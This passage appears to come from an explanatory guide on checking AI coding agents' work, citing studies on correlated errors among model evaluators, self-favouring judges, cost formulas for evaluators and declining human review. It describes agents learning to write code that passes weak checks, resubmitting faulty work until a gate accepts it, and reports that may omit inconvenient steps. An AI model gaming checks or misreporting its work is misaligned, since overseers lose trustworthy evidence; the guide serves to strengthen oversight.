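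When a stop is unavoidable, it should cause little delay. The agent can set the disputed feature aside and continue with work that doesn't depend on it, and the receptionist can answer the questions in the morning.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

Adding evaluators from other companies may not bring the number of missed faults down from 15 to near 4, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

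Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models were also more likely to share mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the two most accurate models may therefore be a poor way to get independent opinions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Comparing models fairly requires an adjustment for chance, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A standard correction, which Goel and colleagues extended to use the probabilities a model gives each answer, is

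κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

They then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

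Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself, and it underrates stronger ones because it rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong.

### What a panel of evaluators is worth

If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much independent evidence as

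k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

unrelated judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 for nine models, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. More judges of the same sort would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

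*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, because the models shared errors. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove these errors. A unanimous vote by ten models is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

A majority vote can be worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The best model was right 90.5% of the time and the majority vote 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the wrong models usually agreed with one another, so voting couldn't find the right answer.

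The voting rule also affects whether the gate is more likely to miss faults or reject good work. Suppose three evaluators each catch 70% of faults and reject 5% of good work. If their errors were independent, rejecting work whenever any of them objects would catch 97% of faults but reject 14% of good work. A majority vote would catch 78% of faults and reject less than 1% of good work. If they always made the same errors, both rules would give the original 70% and 5%, at three times the price of one evaluator. Real evaluators share some of their errors, so a real panel's results lie somewhere between these two cases.

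Most of these measurements come from questions or texts with a fixed set of possible verdicts. Nobody has measured the overlap for evaluators that open a website and query its database. If two evaluators run the same query, they will see the same correct result, but they may both fail to run it.

A person or a program is likely to add more to the quality gate than another model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers, with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for an AI and a human. If the clinic has money for a third evaluator, it would probably do better to pay someone to write more tests. It can still run two different models on risky features and send their disagreements to the receptionist, provided it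 doesn't treat agreement as proof.

### When an evaluator pays for itself

Let π be the share of faulty work among the pieces that reach the evaluator, s the share of those faults that it catches, and f its false-alarm rate. Each check costs c, each false alarm costs R, and each missed fault costs L more than it would have cost to fix before release. Per piece of work, the evaluator saves πsL and costs c + (1 − π)fR. It pays for itself if

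L > (c + (1 − π)fR) / (πs).

In the worked example, if the checks catch faults independently, 964 pieces of work reach the evaluator and 14 of them are faulty. At $3.50 per check and $10 per false alarm, the evaluator costs about $3,850 and catches 9.8 faults, so it breaks even if a missed fault costs about $390. If the checks catch the same faults, the evaluator catches only 5 that the tests missed, and the break-even cost rises to about $770. Without tests or rules before it, the same evaluator would break even at about $114.

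In the formula, s must therefore be the evaluator's catch rate on faults that survived the earlier checks, which is usually lower than its rate on faults in general. The best reviewer in BOBA-Bench caught 23% of faults and rejected 8% of correct code. At those rates, the break-even cost in the independent case is about $1,280.

The clinic could reserve the evaluator for features that handle patient data or money, because a page that shows one patient another patient's appointments costs far more than the break-even cost, while a misspelt confirmation message costs far less. As the agent improves, π falls and the break-even cost rises, which is why Anthropic could drop some checks when a better model came out.

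### Runs too long to read

An evaluator or a person can review only what fits into the available time and context. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that the trajectory of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. In ordinary prose, that would be roughly 75,000 words, or five hours of reading. A reviewer who reads only the end may miss a decisive error made early on.

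A reviewer can start with the tool calls that changed something, checking what evidence the agent had at the time and whether the user had asked for the change. The reviewer then traces each claim in the closing report back to a tool result. A program can extract both lists from the log without a model, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on a summary that might leave out an inconvenient step. This method will miss things the agent should have done but didn't, which the acceptance criteria are meant to catch.

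Splitting the run into stages with a check after each one also reduces the reading, but the checks need a reference outside the run. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined 135 automatically produced programs for checking the final result of computer tasks. Of these, 76 referred only to values the run had computed, so they could accept a run whose figures were all wrong but agreed with one another. Before using the checks, the researchers tied them to known correct values. At the clinic, a check on the reminder count should use the appointment list in the database rather than the agent's own list.

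Nobody can yet say when such a set of checks is complete. For ordinary software, developers can measure test coverage, such as the share of code lines that the tests execute. Huo and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for agents, whose behaviour also depends on memory, tool choice and the order of steps.

### Agents that learn to satisfy the gate

*Measuring the Checker* (2026) describes the problem for programs that run on graphics chips. Developers use automatic correctness checks to rank models that write such programs and to reward them in training. If the check is weak, the model learns to write code that passes but is wrong in ways the check can't detect. The paper proposes testing the check itself with planted faults.

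A gate can also select for faulty work without any training. Suppose the agent can't build a certain feature correctly, so every version it submits is faulty, and each has a new chance of passing. In the independent case of the worked gate, where 8.4% of faulty pieces pass, the chance that at least one version passes is 23% over three versions and 58% over ten. In the other case, where 30% of faulty pieces pass, the chance is 66% over three versions. This is another reason to call a person after about three repairs. Work that passed on a late attempt also deserves more suspicion than work that passed on the first.

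People who adjust the agent's prompts until more work passes exert the same pressure. The clinic's vendor should keep some tests out of the gate and never report their results to the agent or use them to tune it. If the share of work that passes the gate rises while the agent's work fails the reserved tests as often as before, the agent has improved only at passing the gate, not at the job.

### How much people can review

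The hardest cases at the gate go to people, who have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

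Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half of pull requests.

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved without comment about twice as many as before. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number without any human review grew roughly ninefold.

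He and colleagues found no sign that quality fell. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures don't capture faults that nobody has noticed or code that has become harder to maintain. The company may also have given AI the safer changes. The study rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't establish that AI review catches the faults that human review used to find.

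Recorded human review is even rarer in open-source projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only by AI agents, and 16% showed some human participation.

In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of all agents' pull requests and 30.8% of all human ones, so this doesn't suggest that they neglect AI-written code in particular. The true shares are probably higher, because people can inspect code without leaving a record. About 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human work. A count of human comments therefore overstates how much of the code people assessed.

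Each AI-written change may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of the same number of conversations, found that developers adopted suggestions from human reviewers more often than those from AI agents.

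### Auditing a sample or reviewing everything

A person who spends 15 minutes on each piece of work needs 250 hours to review 1,000 pieces. Reviewing only the 57 that the evaluator rejected takes about 14 hours, but to find what the gate missed, someone also has to examine work that passed.

Auditing a random sample lets the clinic measure how well the gate works in the reviewer time it has. In the worked example, a little over 900 pieces pass, and auditing 100 of them takes 25 hours. If 15 faulty pieces got through, the sample has an 83% chance of containing at least one. If 4 got through, the chance is 37%. One sample can't reliably distinguish the two cases, but several months of samples can. The sample has to be random because an agent or vendor that knows which work will be audited can take special care over it. A person who reviews a few pieces thoroughly is also less likely to fall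 into silent approval.

But an audit misses most of the faults. Sampling 100 of about 918 pieces finds, on average, fewer than 2 of the 15 faults, so about 13 reach patients. If one of those exposes medical records, a good estimate of how often this happens won't protect the patients. Full review gives every fault a chance of being found, and it also teaches the reviewers how the website works, which they'll need to know when it breaks.

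The break-even condition can settle much of this dispute. Suppose a review costs $10 and catches 80% of the remaining faults, and false alarms cost nothing. If 15 of 918 pieces are faulty, reviewing everything pays when a missed fault costs more than about $760 on average. If 4 of 907 are faulty, the break-even cost is about $2,800. The clinic can get the fault rate for this calculation from the audit.

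A clinic should have a person review every change to refunds, logins and patient records, and a random tenth of the rest. Reviewers should write down what they tried, since someone may have given an unrecorded approval without checking anything. The clinic can also plant a few faults among the changes to see how many the reviewers miss. If the reviewers don't have time for all the work that needs full review, the clinic should give the agent less of that work, because they will otherwise approve changes they haven't read.
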